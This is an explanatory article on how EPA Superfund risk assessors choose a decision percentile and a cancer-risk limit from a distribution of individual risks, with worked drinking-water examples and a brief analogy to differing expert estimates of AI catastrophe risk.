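# Selecting a decision percentile from a risk distribution: Superfund cleanups and expert estimates of AI risk

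## What does EPA have to decide at a Superfund site, and what is a risk distribution?

Superfund is the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) programme for cleaning up places contaminated with hazardous substances, such as old waste dumps, factories and military bases. Before EPA decides what to do about a site, risk assessors estimate how likely the contamination is to cause cancer or other harm. People at the same site face different risks, so a full assessment produces a spread of values, and an official has to choose one to act on.

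### What the law requires

Congress created the programme in 1980 through the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA), after the discovery of severe contamination at places such as Love Canal in New York and Times Beach in Missouri. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Environmental Remediation Under the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act* (2025), past and current owners and operators of a site are liable for cleanup costs, as are the firms that produced the waste and the transporters who chose where to dump it. If EPA cannot find these parties, or they cannot pay, a federal trust fund may cover the cost. Federal money cannot cover every contaminated site, so EPA keeps a National Priorities List of the most hazardous ones.

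CERCLA leaves officials to decide, site by site, how far a given contaminant must be cleaned up, according to the Congressional Research Service. The U.S. Code section *Cleanup standards*, added in 1986, sets general requirements. Remedies must protect human health and the environment and be cost-effective. With some exceptions, they must also meet the relevant limits in other environmental laws, including those for drinking water. If hazardous substances remain at the site afterward, the government must review the remedy at least every five years.

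CERCLA requires a regulation called the *National Oil and Hazardous Substances Pollution Contingency Plan* (the National Contingency Plan), which is in the Code of Federal Regulations. Its section on the *Remedial investigation/feasibility study and selection of remedy* describes how the agency in charge decides on a cleanup. In the remedial investigation, the agency samples soil and water, works out how people might come into contact with the contamination, and carries out a baseline risk assessment. EPA's *Risk Assessment Guidance for Superfund (RAGS) Part A* explains that a baseline assessment estimates the harm that would follow if nobody did anything to control the contamination. In the feasibility study, the agency develops and compares possible remedies, one of which is always to do nothing.

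EPA uses the result to decide whether to act at all and, if so, what concentration of each chemical may remain in the soil or water when the work is over. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, acceptable concentrations of substances that cause cancer are generally those that add between one in a million and one in ten thousand to an individual's lifetime chance of cancer. Officials also compare remedies on nine criteria, which include cost, technical feasibility and the views of the state and the local community. Protection of health and the environment is a threshold criterion, so officials weigh cost only among the remedies that meet it.

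### The risk equation

EPA's *Risk Assessment Guidance for Superfund* (2001), in its volume on probabilistic methods, sets out the calculation for a person who drinks contaminated water. Assessors first work out the person's average daily dose, which EPA calls the chronic daily intake (CDI):

CDI = (C × IR × EF × ED) ÷ (BW × AT)

They then multiply the dose by a measure of how strongly the chemical causes cancer:

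Risk = CDI × CSF

| Symbol | Meaning | Unit | Example value |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Concentration of the chemical in the water | mg per litre | 0.01 |
| IR | Ingestion rate: how much water the person drinks | litres per day | 2 |
| EF | Exposure frequency | days per year | 350 |
| ED | Exposure duration | years | 30 |
| BW | Body weight | kg | 70 |
| AT | Averaging time: 70 years × 365 days for substances that cause cancer | days | 25,550 |
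| CSF | Cancer slope factor: the added lifetime risk for each unit of daily dose | per mg/kg per day | 0.05 |

The ingestion rate, body weight and averaging time in the last column are EPA's example values; the rest are illustrative. The averaging time is 70 years, even if the person drank the water for only 30 of them, because the slope factor relates cancer to a dose averaged over a whole lifetime.

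With these values the daily dose comes to about 0.00012 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and the risk to 5.9 × 10⁻⁶, or roughly six in a million. This is the added chance that the person will develop cancer at some time in life because of the water, over and above the chance that he or she has anyway. (For harms other than cancer, assessors use a different test. They divide the daily dose by a reference dose, and the result is a ratio and not a probability.)

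Assessors who use a slope factor assume that risk is proportional to dose, so halving the concentration halves the estimated risk. They can therefore solve the equation for the concentration that gives a chosen risk. To reduce this person's risk to one in a million, the concentration has to fall from 0.01 to about 0.0017 milligrams per litre. A concentration calculated this way is called a preliminary remediation goal (PRG), an initial estimate of how clean the site needs to be.

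### Why one site has many risks

The calculation above describes one person. Suppose a neighbour drinks from the same supply, but only one litre a day, and moves away after nine years. If all the other values stay the same, the neighbour's risk is about 0.9 in a million, less than a sixth of the first person's. Although both drink the same water, the first person's risk is well above one in a million and the neighbour's is just below it.

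Any of the exposure terms can vary in this way. People differ in weight, how long they live in one house and how many days a year they are at home, and contamination may be heavier in one part of a site than in another. People also differ in how they respond to the same dose.

The simplest approach is a point estimate, in which assessors choose one fixed value for each term and calculate one risk. EPA requires this step at every site. The arithmetic is simple, the agency publishes standard input values, and the result is easy to explain. But a point estimate doesn't show how many people face a higher risk than the one calculated. EPA acknowledges that a point estimate meant to represent a highly exposed person could fall at the 90th percentile of the true spread of risks, at the 99.9th, or somewhere else, and that the official in charge would not know which.

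### How Monte Carlo analysis produces a distribution

The alternative is to describe the inputs as distributions. A distribution is a set of possible values together with how common or how likely each one is. In one of the guidance's examples, daily tap water intake across the US population follows a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve with most people bunched at low values and a long tail of people who drink much more. About half the population drinks more than one litre a day, and about 10 per cent drinks more than two. Another example uses a symmetrical bell curve for adult body weight, with a mean of 71.7 kilograms.

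Once several inputs vary together, a formula for the resulting spread of risks is usually out of reach. Assessors therefore get a computer to approximate it by brute repetition, a technique known as Monte Carlo analysis, which the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied to uncertainty in the hydrogen bomb project at Los Alamos in the 1940s. The steps are these:

1. The assessors specify a distribution for each input that varies, and a fixed value for each one that does not.
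2. The computer draws one value at random from each distribution, puts the values into the risk equation and records the risk.
3. It repeats the draw many times, perhaps 10,000.
4. The recorded risks, taken together, form the risk distribution.

EPA suggests thinking of each draw as one person and the whole run as a population. The first draw might be someone who drinks two litres a day and weighs 65 kilograms, and the second might be someone who drinks one litre and weighs 72. With the other values from the table above, their risks are about 6.3 and 2.9 in a million. These people are hypothetical, but the whole run shows how often risks of different sizes would occur among people exposed in this way.

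The simplest simulation draws each input independently, which gives wrong results if two inputs are correlated, as body weight and skin area are. Assessors can account for these correlations, and they may also need to cut off the extreme ends of an input's distribution to exclude impossible values. In human health assessments, EPA keeps the cancer slope factor at a single value, so the resulting risk distribution reflects differences in exposure but not in how susceptible people are to the same dose.

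The results also vary somewhat between runs, because each run draws different random numbers. They vary most at the top of the distribution, where there are few values. In a run of 10,000 draws, only ten risks lie above the 99.9th percentile. The guidance sets no minimum number of draws, but it recommends enough to keep the percentiles that matter for the decision stable from one run to the next. It says that 5,000 might be enough for the middle of a distribution but too few for the 95th percentile.

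A probabilistic assessment takes more time and expertise than a point estimate, and EPA does not want one at every site. EPA's web page *Risk Assessment Guidance for Superfund (RAGS) Volume III*, last updated in September 2025, still offers the 2001 guidance and describes the same approach, in which assessors start with a point estimate and add complexity only until the analysis is sufficient for the decision.

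### Reading a percentile

A percentile is the value below which a given share of a distribution lies. If the 95th percentile of a risk distribution is seven in a million, 95 per cent of the people in it have a risk below seven in a million and the other 5 per cent have a higher risk.

Percentiles are easiest to read from a cumulative curve. The horizontal axis shows risk, and the vertical axis shows the share of people whose risk is no greater than that. The curve climbs from zero to one, usually in a stretched S shape. The 95th percentile is the risk at which the curve reaches 0.95. A reader can also start from a level of risk that causes concern and read off the share of people at or below it.

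In a simplified version of the drinking-water example, only the ingestion rate varies, following the tap-water distribution above, and everything else stays at the values in the first table. Because only one input varies, the percentiles can be calculated directly from the formula for the lognormal distribution, without simulation.

| Percentile | Water intake (litres per day) | Added lifetime cancer risk (per million) |
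|---|---|---|
| 50th | 0.95 | 2.8 |
| 90th | 2.0 | 5.8 |
| 95th | 2.5 | 7.2 |
| 99th | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| 99.9th | 5.6 | 16.5 |

Risk rises faster at the higher percentiles. It increases by three in a million between the 50th and 90th percentiles, and by nine in a million between the 95th and 99.9th, a range that covers less than 5 per cent of the population.

### Variability and uncertainty

An input can have a spread of values because of variability or uncertainty. Variability means real differences between people, places or times. For example, some residents drink half a litre of tap water a day and others drink three. Uncertainty means lack of knowledge. If assessors have taken only a handful of samples from a well, they do not know its average concentration precisely. More samples would reduce that uncertainty. A larger survey of residents would show more accurately how much their water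 intake differs, but it would not reduce the differences.

One set of data can involve both variability and uncertainty. A survey of how long workers spend inside a contaminated building shows variability among the workers, but because it covers only some of them, it leaves some uncertainty about the average for the whole workforce. EPA advises assessors not to combine the two in a single risk distribution, because the result is hard to interpret. The example in the table above includes only variability.

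### The choice of a percentile

Superfund assessments describe two levels of exposure. Central tendency exposure (CTE) is the exposure of an average or typical person, usually the mean or the median. Reasonable maximum exposure (RME) is the highest exposure reasonably expected to occur at the site. EPA generally bases its decisions on the RME. When it has a risk distribution, its guidance places the RME risk between the 90th and the 99.9th percentile.

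To reach a decision, an official needs both a percentile and a level of risk to compare it with. The guidance shows one risk distribution with the 95th percentile marked on it, and two possible levels of concern, one below the mark and one above. Cleanup may be warranted if the official uses the lower level, but may be unnecessary if the official uses the higher one.

Changing the percentile can have the same effect, even when the data and the equation stay the same. Suppose the official responsible for the drinking-water site sets the level of concern at ten in a million (one in 100,000). The risk is 5.8 in a million at the 90th percentile and 7.2 at the 95th, so at either percentile the water can stay as it is. At the 99th percentile the risk is 10.7 in a million, and there is a case for cleaning the water up. The risk reaches ten in a million at about the 98.7th percentile, well inside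 the range that EPA allows. The percentile also affects the second decision. If the aim is a risk of one in a million, an official who uses the 95th percentile has to reduce the concentration to about 1.4 micrograms per litre, and one who uses the 99.9th has to reduce it to 0.6.

The same difficulty arises when experts give very different probabilities for a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI). A government that acts on the median estimate may adopt a different policy from one that acts on an estimate near the top of the range, even if both have the same estimates.

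## Where do the limits of one in a million and one in ten thousand come from?

Both limits are in the National Contingency Plan, the regulation that EPA rewrote in 1990 after Congress amended the Superfund law. One in a million came from food and drug regulation, where it stood for a risk small enough to ignore. EPA had already used one in ten thousand as an upper limit. Regulators assume that any dose of a carcinogen carries some risk, so EPA had to decide how much risk to accept rather than find the dose at which a chemical becomes dangerous.

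### What the rule requires

Under section 300.430 of the Code of Federal Regulations, acceptable concentrations of a carcinogen generally give an individual an "excess upper bound lifetime cancer risk" of between one in a million (10⁻⁶) and one in ten thousand (10⁻⁴). "Excess" means added risk, and "upper bound" means assessors estimate the risk on the high side, so the true risk is probably lower.

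The rule also makes 10⁻⁶ the point of departure, meaning that officials start from this risk level when they set a cleanup goal and other environmental laws provide no suitable limit. If there is a legal limit for the chemical in drinking water, for example, they normally start from that limit instead.

The range applies to each person's risk, regardless of how many people are exposed. Suppose that everyone who drinks from a contaminated source has an added lifetime cancer risk of one in 10,000. If the source is a well that serves 20 people, the expected number of extra cancers is 0.002. If it supplies a town of 50,000, the expected number is five, but the source is at the same point in the range.

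For harms other than cancer, the rule has no numerical range. EPA's *Regional Removal Management Levels (RMLs) Frequent Questions* paraphrases the standard as requiring that people, including sensitive groups, can be exposed for all or part of a lifetime without adverse effects, with an adequate margin of safety. In practice, assessors divide a person's daily dose by the reference dose, which is an estimate of the daily dose that is unlikely to do appreciable harm over a lifetime. The result is the hazard quotient, and the usual limit is 1. The hazard index is the sum of the quotients for several chemicals or routes of exposure. If two chemicals damage the liver, and a resident takes in 0.6 of the reference dose of one and 0.7 of the other, the index is 1.3, even though each quotient is below 1.

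An index of 2 does not mean a person is twice as likely to fall ill as at an index of 1. The reference dose for any particular chemical is uncertain by perhaps a factor of ten.

### One in a million before Superfund

Kelly (1991) collected explanations of the one-in-a-million figure, at least one of them from a federal agency, and found no agreement. One person assumed that regulators liked the sound of the phrase. Another attributed it to a political decision that several agencies made behind closed doors in the 1970s. These anonymous remarks are weak evidence about where the number came from, but they suggest that many of the people who used it did not know.

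Kelly also traced the one-in-a-million figure through the regulatory record and calls its origin arbitrary. The idea developed from a 1961 proposal by two scientists at the National Cancer Institute. The Food and Drug Administration settled on one in a million in about 1977 and used it as a screening level for "essentially zero" risk.

A very low risk limit is more demanding as a cleanup goal than as a screening level. A regulator who screens chemicals uses the limit only to decide which risks are too small to investigate further, so setting it very low costs little. With a cleanup goal, somebody has to pay to reach the limit. When EPA adopted 10⁻⁶ for Superfund, it therefore had to decide whether every site should meet that level or whether some could be left with a higher risk.

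### How EPA arrived at the range

Under the 1985 National Contingency Plan, officials chose cost-effective remedies that reduced the threat to health and the environment, and based cleanup levels on federal standards. The 1986 amendments to the Superfund law required EPA to revise the plan. In the preamble to its 1988 proposal, EPA described risks between one in ten thousand (10⁻⁴) and one in ten million (10⁻⁷) as generally protective.

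EPA published the final rule in March 1990, and it took effect on 9 April, according to *The 1990 National Contingency Plan* (Starfield, 1990). Starfield was the EPA attorney mainly responsible for the rule's legal issues. The final range was 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶. EPA had raised the strict end from 10⁻⁷ and left the loose end unchanged.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, later upheld the range in *State of Ohio v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1993), and its opinion describes several of EPA's reasons for choosing it. EPA had used 10⁻⁴ as an upper limit before. Many of the standards that Congress wanted to apply at Superfund sites also allowed risks above 10⁻⁶, and EPA would have treated some of them as unsafe if it had required 10⁻⁶ everywhere. The agency preferred results near the strict end of the range, so it started from 10⁻⁶, but it wanted room to depart from that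 level because of exposure, uncertainty or technical limits at a particular site.

These reasons support allowing risks above one in a million, but they do not show that one in ten thousand is the right upper limit. EPA itself described the range as its opinion of what was generally acceptable.

The drinking-water programme had a health goal of zero for many carcinogens. EPA declined to apply those goals at Superfund sites, which would have avoided the choice of a risk limit, because nobody can show that a site has met them. An instrument that reads zero may be too insensitive to detect what is there. Where the health goal is zero, the rule instead requires the enforceable drinking-water limit, which regulators set as close to the goal as they consider feasible, given technology and cost.

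Some commenters on the 1988 proposal thought it was too flexible. They expected officials to choose different remedies for similar sites, and the responsible companies to find the decisions hard to predict. EPA (1990) replied in the preamble to the final rule that rigid criteria would make decisions easier to reproduce but would not suit sites that differed so much. EPA did add structure by stating which of its nine criteria a remedy had to meet and which ones officials could trade off against each other.

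### The states' challenge

Pennsylvania and eight other states sued over the new plan in June 1990, according to *What Is Wrong With the 1990 National Contingency Plan?* (1990), an article by a lawyer who had worked for New Jersey and Pennsylvania. The states argued that a risk above 10⁻⁶ was never acceptable. The law requires remedies that protect human health, and in their view EPA was using cost to decide how much protection people received. The D.C. Circuit decided the combined cases in July 1993.

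The judges rejected this argument because it assumed what the states had to prove, that a remedy leaving a risk above 10⁻⁶ was not protective. They wrote that the law required remedies to be protective, not "as protective as conceivably possible". EPA could therefore consider cost, but only when choosing among protective remedies.

The states also argued that the range was too loose. EPA had concluded that every level within it was protective, and the states offered no evidence that a risk of one in ten thousand was unsafe. The judges gave EPA's finding "significant deference" and ruled that the agency could lawfully use the range, but they did not assess for themselves whether that risk is safe.

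Finally, the states said that EPA had not justified using a range instead of a single number. The judges accepted EPA's explanation that it had to reconcile several legal duties, including a duty to use permanent solutions as far as practicable. They found a flexible goal reasonable as long as the result remained protective.

Congress has sometimes written stricter laws. Under the Delaney Clause, a colour additive counts as unsafe if it causes cancer in people or animals, and in 1987 the same court refused to allow an exception for trivial risks. The states cited that decision in another part of their case, about five-year site reviews, but the judges answered that the Superfund law was worded less rigidly.

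### One level for acting, another for the goal

EPA uses the two ends of the range for different decisions. Don Clay, then the assistant administrator in charge of the Superfund programme, explained how in a 1991 memo to regional directors, *Role of the Baseline Risk Assessment in Superfund Remedy Selection Decisions*. EPA generally has no reason to act if the RME risk is below 10⁻⁴ and the hazard quotient is below 1. If the cancer risk is above 10⁻⁴, action is generally warranted. Once EPA has decided to act, the initial cleanup goal comes from other legal limits or from the 10⁻⁶ point of departure.

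Officials compare a person's cumulative risk with 10⁻⁴. If three chemicals at a site each add a risk of 4 × 10⁻⁵ to the same person, the total is 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, and there is a case for action even though no single chemical would justify it. Assessors must also consider how people may reasonably use the land in future, and they cannot assume that a fence will keep people out.

The arrangement can produce odd results. Suppose one site has a risk of 9 × 10⁻⁵ and another has a risk of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. EPA may leave the first alone. At the second, where the risk is less than twice as high, the initial goal is to reduce it by a factor of 150. If the cleanup meets that goal, the second site will have about a ninetieth of the risk at the first.

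The legal explanation is that different sections of the law govern the two decisions. EPA first has to find an unacceptable risk and determine that action is necessary to protect health or the environment. The cleanup standards that Congress added in 1986 apply only after it has done so.

EPA generally uses 10⁻⁴ as the boundary, but Clay described it as "not a discrete line", and officials may accept a slightly higher risk if site conditions justify it. They may also act on a lower risk, for instance because the assessment is uncertain, but must then explain why in the formal record of the decision. A breach of a drinking-water limit generally warrants action even where the calculated risk is below 10⁻⁴, and damage to wildlife or its habitat may too. Clay's memo is guidance, so EPA officials can depart from it at a particular site.

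EPA still describes 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ as its generally acceptable risk range on its frequent-questions page about removal levels, last updated on 23 March 2026. The page also quotes the 1991 memo on when to act. Removals are short-term cleanups for urgent threats. To help officials decide when to consider one, EPA publishes concentrations calculated from a risk of about 10⁻⁴ for a single chemical. It uses a stricter level, about 10⁻⁶, to screen out chemicals that need no further study, according to its *Regional Removal Management Levels (RMLs) User's Guide*.

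| Decision | Added lifetime cancer risk | Hazard quotient |
|---|---|---|
| Does a chemical need further study? | About 10⁻⁶, for one chemical | 1 |
| Does the site need a long-term cleanup? | 10⁻⁴, for all chemicals together | 1 |
| Where does the cleanup goal start? | 10⁻⁶, unless another legal limit applies | 1 |
| Should officials consider a short-term removal? | About 10⁻⁴, for one chemical | Up to 3 |

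### How the final cleanup level moves within the range

Officials start from 10⁻⁶ but often have reasons to finish somewhere else. Those reasons come from the nine criteria for comparing remedies, which the 1990 rule sorts into three groups:

- **Threshold criteria:** protection of health and the environment, and compliance with other environmental laws. A remedy has to meet both, although officials can waive a particular legal requirement in some circumstances.
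- **Balancing criteria:** long-term effectiveness and permanence; treatment that makes the waste less toxic, less mobile or smaller in volume; short-term effectiveness; technical and practical feasibility; and cost.
- **Modifying criteria:** acceptance by the state and by the community.

Suppose that officials are comparing four ways to deal with contaminated soil. The first costs $2 million and leaves a risk of 3 × 10⁻⁴. It fails the protection test, so its low price is irrelevant. The second costs $6 million and leaves a risk of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the third costs $9 million and leaves 8 × 10⁻⁶, and the fourth costs $40 million and leaves 10⁻⁶. All three are within the range. For an extra $3 million, the third remedy removes a further 42 in a million of risk compared with the second. The fourth removes only another seven in a million, for an extra $31 million. Officials could reasonably choose the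 third and set the final cleanup level at a risk of eight in a million. (These figures are illustrative.)

They would not decide on these numbers alone. The rule gives extra weight to long-term effectiveness and treatment, so a remedy that destroys the contamination has an advantage over one that buries it. A remedy that exposes neighbours to dust for several years may rate lower on short-term effectiveness. The model table that Clay attached to the memo includes final cleanup levels with risks of 1 × 10⁻⁵ and 6 × 10⁻⁶, which are above the point of departure but well inside the range.

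How EPA counts costs also affects the comparison. In 1990 the agency followed a government-wide instruction to discount future costs at 10 per cent a year. Thirty years of maintenance at $1 million a year has a present value of about $9.4 million at that rate, and about $15.4 million at the 5 per cent that some commenters preferred. These commenters feared that the higher rate would favour remedies that leave waste in place and need decades of maintenance. EPA kept the 10 per cent rate but said it would follow any change in the instruction. It also declined to count falls in nearby property values as a cost of leaving waste behind, partly because the contamination, not the cleanup, had caused them.

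### The limit and the percentile work together

How much protection people get depends on two separate policy choices: the limit on risk and whose risk officials compare with it. The 1990 rule gives the range of limits, and EPA's 2001 guidance gives the range of percentiles.

In the drinking-water example from the previous section, the water contained 10 micrograms of the chemical per litre. Scaling that concentration up or down gives the highest level that meets each combination of limit and percentile.

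| Limit on added lifetime risk | Applied at the median | Applied at the 95th percentile | Applied at the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 3.6 µg/L | 1.4 µg/L | 0.93 µg/L |
| 3 in a million | 11 µg/L | 4.2 µg/L | 2.8 µg/L |
| 10 in a million | 36 µg/L | 14 µg/L | 9.3 µg/L |

An official who applies a limit of one in a million at the median can leave 3.6 micrograms per litre in the water. One who applies a limit of three in a million at the 99th percentile has to reduce the concentration to 2.8. The second rule leaves everyone who drinks the water with a lower risk, even though its limit is three times higher. This happens whenever the limits differ by a smaller factor than the risks at the two percentiles. Here the limits differ by a factor of 3 and the risks by a factor of about 3.8.

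In this example, the choice of limit can make more difference than the choice of percentile. The acceptable range spans a factor of 100, while the risk at the 99.9th percentile is only 2.8 times the risk at the 90th. The choice of percentile matters more when exposure varies more widely. For example, in a lognormal distribution where the risk at the 99th percentile is 33 times the median, the risk at the 99.9th percentile is about 15 times the risk at the 90th. If officials limit the median risk to one in a million, a person at the 99th percentile has a risk of 33 in a million. If they limit the risk at the 99th percentile to ten in a million, the median falls to 0.3 in a million.

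## Who is the "reasonable maximum" person, and where in the distribution does that person stand?

The reasonable maximum person is a hypothetical person EPA constructs from assumptions about how much contaminated water or soil someone takes in, on how many days a year and for how many years. EPA published the rules in RAGS Part A in December 1989, a few months before the final National Contingency Plan. The agency recommended percentiles for several of the inputs, but it defined the reasonable maximum exposure (RME) itself only in words, as the highest exposure reasonably expected to occur at a site.

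### Why EPA gave up the upper-bound estimate

Before 1989, assessors generally estimated two exposures, an average and an upper bound. The gap between them gave officials some idea of how uncertain the estimates were. But EPA objected that the upper bound could be higher than any possible exposure and that the average could be lower than the exposure of much of the population.

The Times Beach risk assessment assumed that a child swallows 10,000 milligrams of soil a day, which shows how extreme an upper bound could be. Researchers later measured soil intake and found that children aged one to four averaged about 30 to 60 milligrams a day. EPA cut its own figure to 200 milligrams, which it regarded as the 95th percentile. This change reduces the estimated risk from swallowing soil by a factor of 50.

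The RME replaced the pair with a single estimate meant to be "well above the average case" but "still within the range of possible exposures". Most people at the site should be less exposed than this person, but such a person must be possible. This description covers a wide range: in the tap-water distribution used earlier, where the median person drinks about one litre a day, it fits both someone who drinks two litres and someone who drinks 5.6. EPA accepted that assessors could not determine what was reasonable from numbers alone and told them to use professional judgement. It later brought back an average estimate, the CTE, to accompany the RME.

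When a person is exposed to contamination in several ways, the total must also be an exposure that somebody could reasonably have. For example, a resident may drink from a polluted well and also swallow polluted soil. Assessors cannot simply add up the highest exposure for each route, because the person who drinks the most water may not be the one who swallows the most soil.

### People who may never live there

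The "reasonable maximum" person may be a future resident of the site. Under the 1989 manual, assessors assume that homes will be built there if that seems possible. An old factory near a residential district could reasonably become housing. EPA considered homes unlikely at a factory in a remote area with little growth, and suggested that assessors consider recreational use instead.

Viscusi and Hamilton (1997), in *The Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Reforms for Superfund*, argued that in practice EPA's analysts assumed development wherever it was feasible, without asking how likely it was. They quoted an account by Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, of a waste dump in New Hampshire. One company went to court over the last part of the cleanup, which would cost $9.3 million. The soil was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts on 70 days a year, and burning it would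 have raised that to 245 days. The land was a swamp where nobody expected children to play.

That is one extreme case, but Viscusi and Hamilton also studied a national sample of sites where EPA made cleanup decisions in 1991 and 1992. At 126 of them, the estimated risk was high enough to justify action. If officials had ignored people who might live on the site in the future, the number would have fallen to 86.

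A percentile depends on which population the assessors have in mind. If nobody lives on the land, the 95th percentile describes the people who would live there if someone built houses. It doesn't indicate whether anyone will live there.

### The calculation for drinking water

The exposure inputs for the first person in the drinking-water example, whose risk is 5.9 in a million, were standard for many years. That person drinks 21,000 litres over 30 years, an average of 0.0117 litres per kilogram of body weight per day over a lifetime.

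EPA's *Superfund Risk Assessment* web page still lists the 1989 manual as current guidance, along with a 2014 update of the standard inputs. In the update, EPA raised the assumed water intake and body weight for adults and shortened the assumed length of residence.

| Input | Earlier value | Value since 2014 | Rule for choosing it in the 1989 manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water intake | 2 litres a day | 2.5 litres a day | 95th percentile, or the 90th if the 95th is unavailable |
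| Exposure frequency | 350 days a year | 350 days a year | 95th percentile, or a reasonably cautious estimate |
| Exposure duration | 30 years | 26 years | 95th percentile, or a reasonably cautious estimate |
| Body weight | 70 kg | 80 kg | Average |
| Averaging time for cancer | 70 years | 70 years | Fixed by convention |

The three changes nearly cancel out. With the new values, the person drinks 22,750 litres but weighs more, so the average daily intake is 0.0111 litres per kilogram of body weight. This lowers the risk by about 5 per cent, to 5.6 in a million, and raises the concentration that meets a limit of one in a million from 1.7 to 1.8 micrograms per litre.

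Assessors set body weight at the average, unlike the other personal inputs. A lower weight would give a higher dose per kilogram, but EPA thought it unreasonable to combine a very low weight with a very high water intake, since the smallest people are unlikely to drink the most water.

### The concentration in the water

The remaining input is the concentration of the chemical. EPA uses the average over the period of exposure, because a person who uses a well for decades does not drink water as contaminated as the worst sample every day. Assessors have only a limited number of samples, whose average may be lower than the true average, so they use the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the mean. This figure is calculated so that it would be at or above the true average in 95 per cent of repeated sampling exercises.

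If the measurements follow a roughly bell-shaped curve, the formula is:

Upper limit = sample mean + t × s ÷ √n

Here n is the number of samples, s is their standard deviation (a measure of how widely they vary), and t is a statistical multiplier that shrinks slightly as the number of samples grows. Suppose ten samples from a well have a mean of 8 micrograms per litre and a standard deviation of 3.45. Then t is 1.83, and the upper limit is 10 micrograms per litre. With the same mean and standard deviation, the limit would be 11.3 for five samples and 8.9 for 40. A company that has to pay for a cleanup may therefore gain from paying for more samples first.

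This limit is easy to confuse with the 95th percentile of the concentrations. In the example, about 5 per cent of individual samples would exceed 13.7 micrograms per litre, but the upper limit on the mean is 10. When there are very few samples, or they vary widely, the calculated limit can be higher than any measured concentration. Assessors then use the highest measured value.

EPA uses the upper limit on the average contaminant concentration in both the reasonable maximum exposure (RME) and central tendency exposure (CTE) estimates. The two people differ in how much they drink and how long they stay, but they drink the same water, so assessors are equally unsure about the average. If assessors used the sample mean for the CTE, the gap between the two estimates would reflect uncertainty about the water as well as differences between residents.

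### Why nobody knows the percentile in advance

The RME person therefore combines high and average values. Each input may have a known percentile, but the percentile of the resulting risk depends on how much every input varies among people at the site, which a point estimate does not show.

If lengths of stay in one home follow a lognormal distribution, a 30-year stay falls at very different percentiles for different kinds of US household. *Quantitative Uncertainty Analysis of Superfund Residential Risk Pathway Models* (Dawoud and Purucker, 1996) reproduces the means and standard deviations for each group from work by Israeli and colleagues.

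| Type of household | Mean stay (years) | Percentile at which 30 years falls |
|---|---|---|
| Renters | 2.4 | 99.7th |
| All households | 4.6 | 98th |
| Owners | 11.4 | 93rd |
| Farms | 17.3 | 86th |

Almost nobody in a district of rented flats stays for the 30 years that an assessor might assume, but about one farm household in seven stays longer than that.

### How high inputs compound

If assessors multiply several inputs, each set at its 95th percentile, the result is usually well above the 95th percentile of the product. Critics call this compounding conservatism. It arises because few people are extreme in every respect.

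The size of the effect is easy to derive in a simple case. Suppose a risk is the product of n independent lognormal inputs, meaning that the logarithm of each input follows a bell curve, and that all these curves have the same standard deviation, σ.

1. The 95th percentile of a bell curve is 1.645 standard deviations above its mean. On the logarithmic scale, each input is therefore 1.645σ above its mean.
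2. Multiplying the inputs means adding their logarithms. The point estimate is n × 1.645σ above the mean of the logarithm of the product.
3. When independent quantities are added, their variations partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the sum is only √n × σ.
4. Dividing the second result by the third gives 1.645 × √n, the number of standard deviations by which the point estimate exceeds the mean.

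For two inputs this is 2.33 standard deviations, or the 99.0th percentile, and for three it is 2.85, or the 99.8th. The common spread σ cancels, so these percentiles don't depend on how much people differ.

If water intake and length of stay are independent, only one person in 400 is above the 95th percentile on both. About one in 100 has a higher product of the two than the point estimate, because some people drink a very large amount for a fairly long time, or a fairly large amount for a very long time.

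The point estimate moves back towards the 95th percentile when one input varies much more than the others, because that input dominates the product. It also moves back if the inputs tend to be high in the same people, for instance if long-term residents also drink more from the well.

### EPA's answer

In the 1989 manual, EPA had already explained that some inputs might be below their maximum values, but that the combination had to give a reasonable maximum. This is a good answer in principle. The table below extends the derivation to cases in which assessors set some inputs at their 95th percentiles and the rest at their medians.

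| Inputs that vary | One set high | Two set high | Three set high | Four set high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88th | 99.0th | – | – |
| 3 | 83rd | 97th | 99.8th | – |
| 4 | 79th | 95th | 99.3rd | 99.95th |

With four inputs of equal spread, setting two high gives exactly the 95th percentile of the product. In an analysis of hazardous-waste disposal outside the Superfund programme, EPA followed a similar rule, setting no more than two inputs at high-end values at a time.

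The inputs to the drinking-water equation, however, do not vary equally. When Dawoud and Purucker simulated cancer risk from drinking groundwater, length of stay accounted for 77 per cent of the variation, water intake for 18 per cent, and body weight, the personal input that EPA sets at the average, for 3 per cent. Using the 5th percentile of adult weight in their distribution, about 57 kilograms, instead of 70 would raise the calculated risk by less than a quarter. Replacing the 30-year stay with the owners' average of 11.4 years would cut it by more than 60 per cent. EPA's choice of an average weight therefore does little to offset the high values for the other inputs.

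### What the studies measured

Burmaster and Harris (1993), in *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments*, argued that EPA's methods were inconsistent with its own policy. They understood the policy to mean that no more than 5 to 10 per cent of the exposed population should have a risk above the cleanup goal. They argued that EPA's standard inputs compounded to give an exposure beyond the RME, so companies and agencies had to clean up further than the policy required.

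In a study for the US Department of Energy, which has its own contaminated sites to clean up, Dawoud and Purucker assigned distributions to the exposure inputs, ran Monte Carlo simulations, and compared the results with the point estimates from EPA's standard inputs. They held the chemical's concentration and toxicity fixed, so their percentiles reflect only differences in exposure.

| Route of exposure | Type of harm | Point estimate divided by simulated 95th percentile |
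|---|---|---|
| Drinking groundwater | Cancer | 1.6 |
| Drinking groundwater | Other | 0.9 |
| Swallowing soil | Cancer | 3.3 |
| Swallowing soil, children | Other | 1.6 |
| Swallowing soil, adults | Other | 7.2 |
| Skin contact with soil | Other | 0.7 |

A value of 1 would mean that the point estimate equaled the 95th percentile. For cancer risk from groundwater, EPA's estimate was about ten times the median and slightly above the 97.5th percentile. For other harms from the same water, it was just below the 95th. The estimates differ because assessors average the dose for these other harms over the period of exposure rather than over a lifetime. The length of stay therefore cancels out, which removes one of the high inputs from the calculation.

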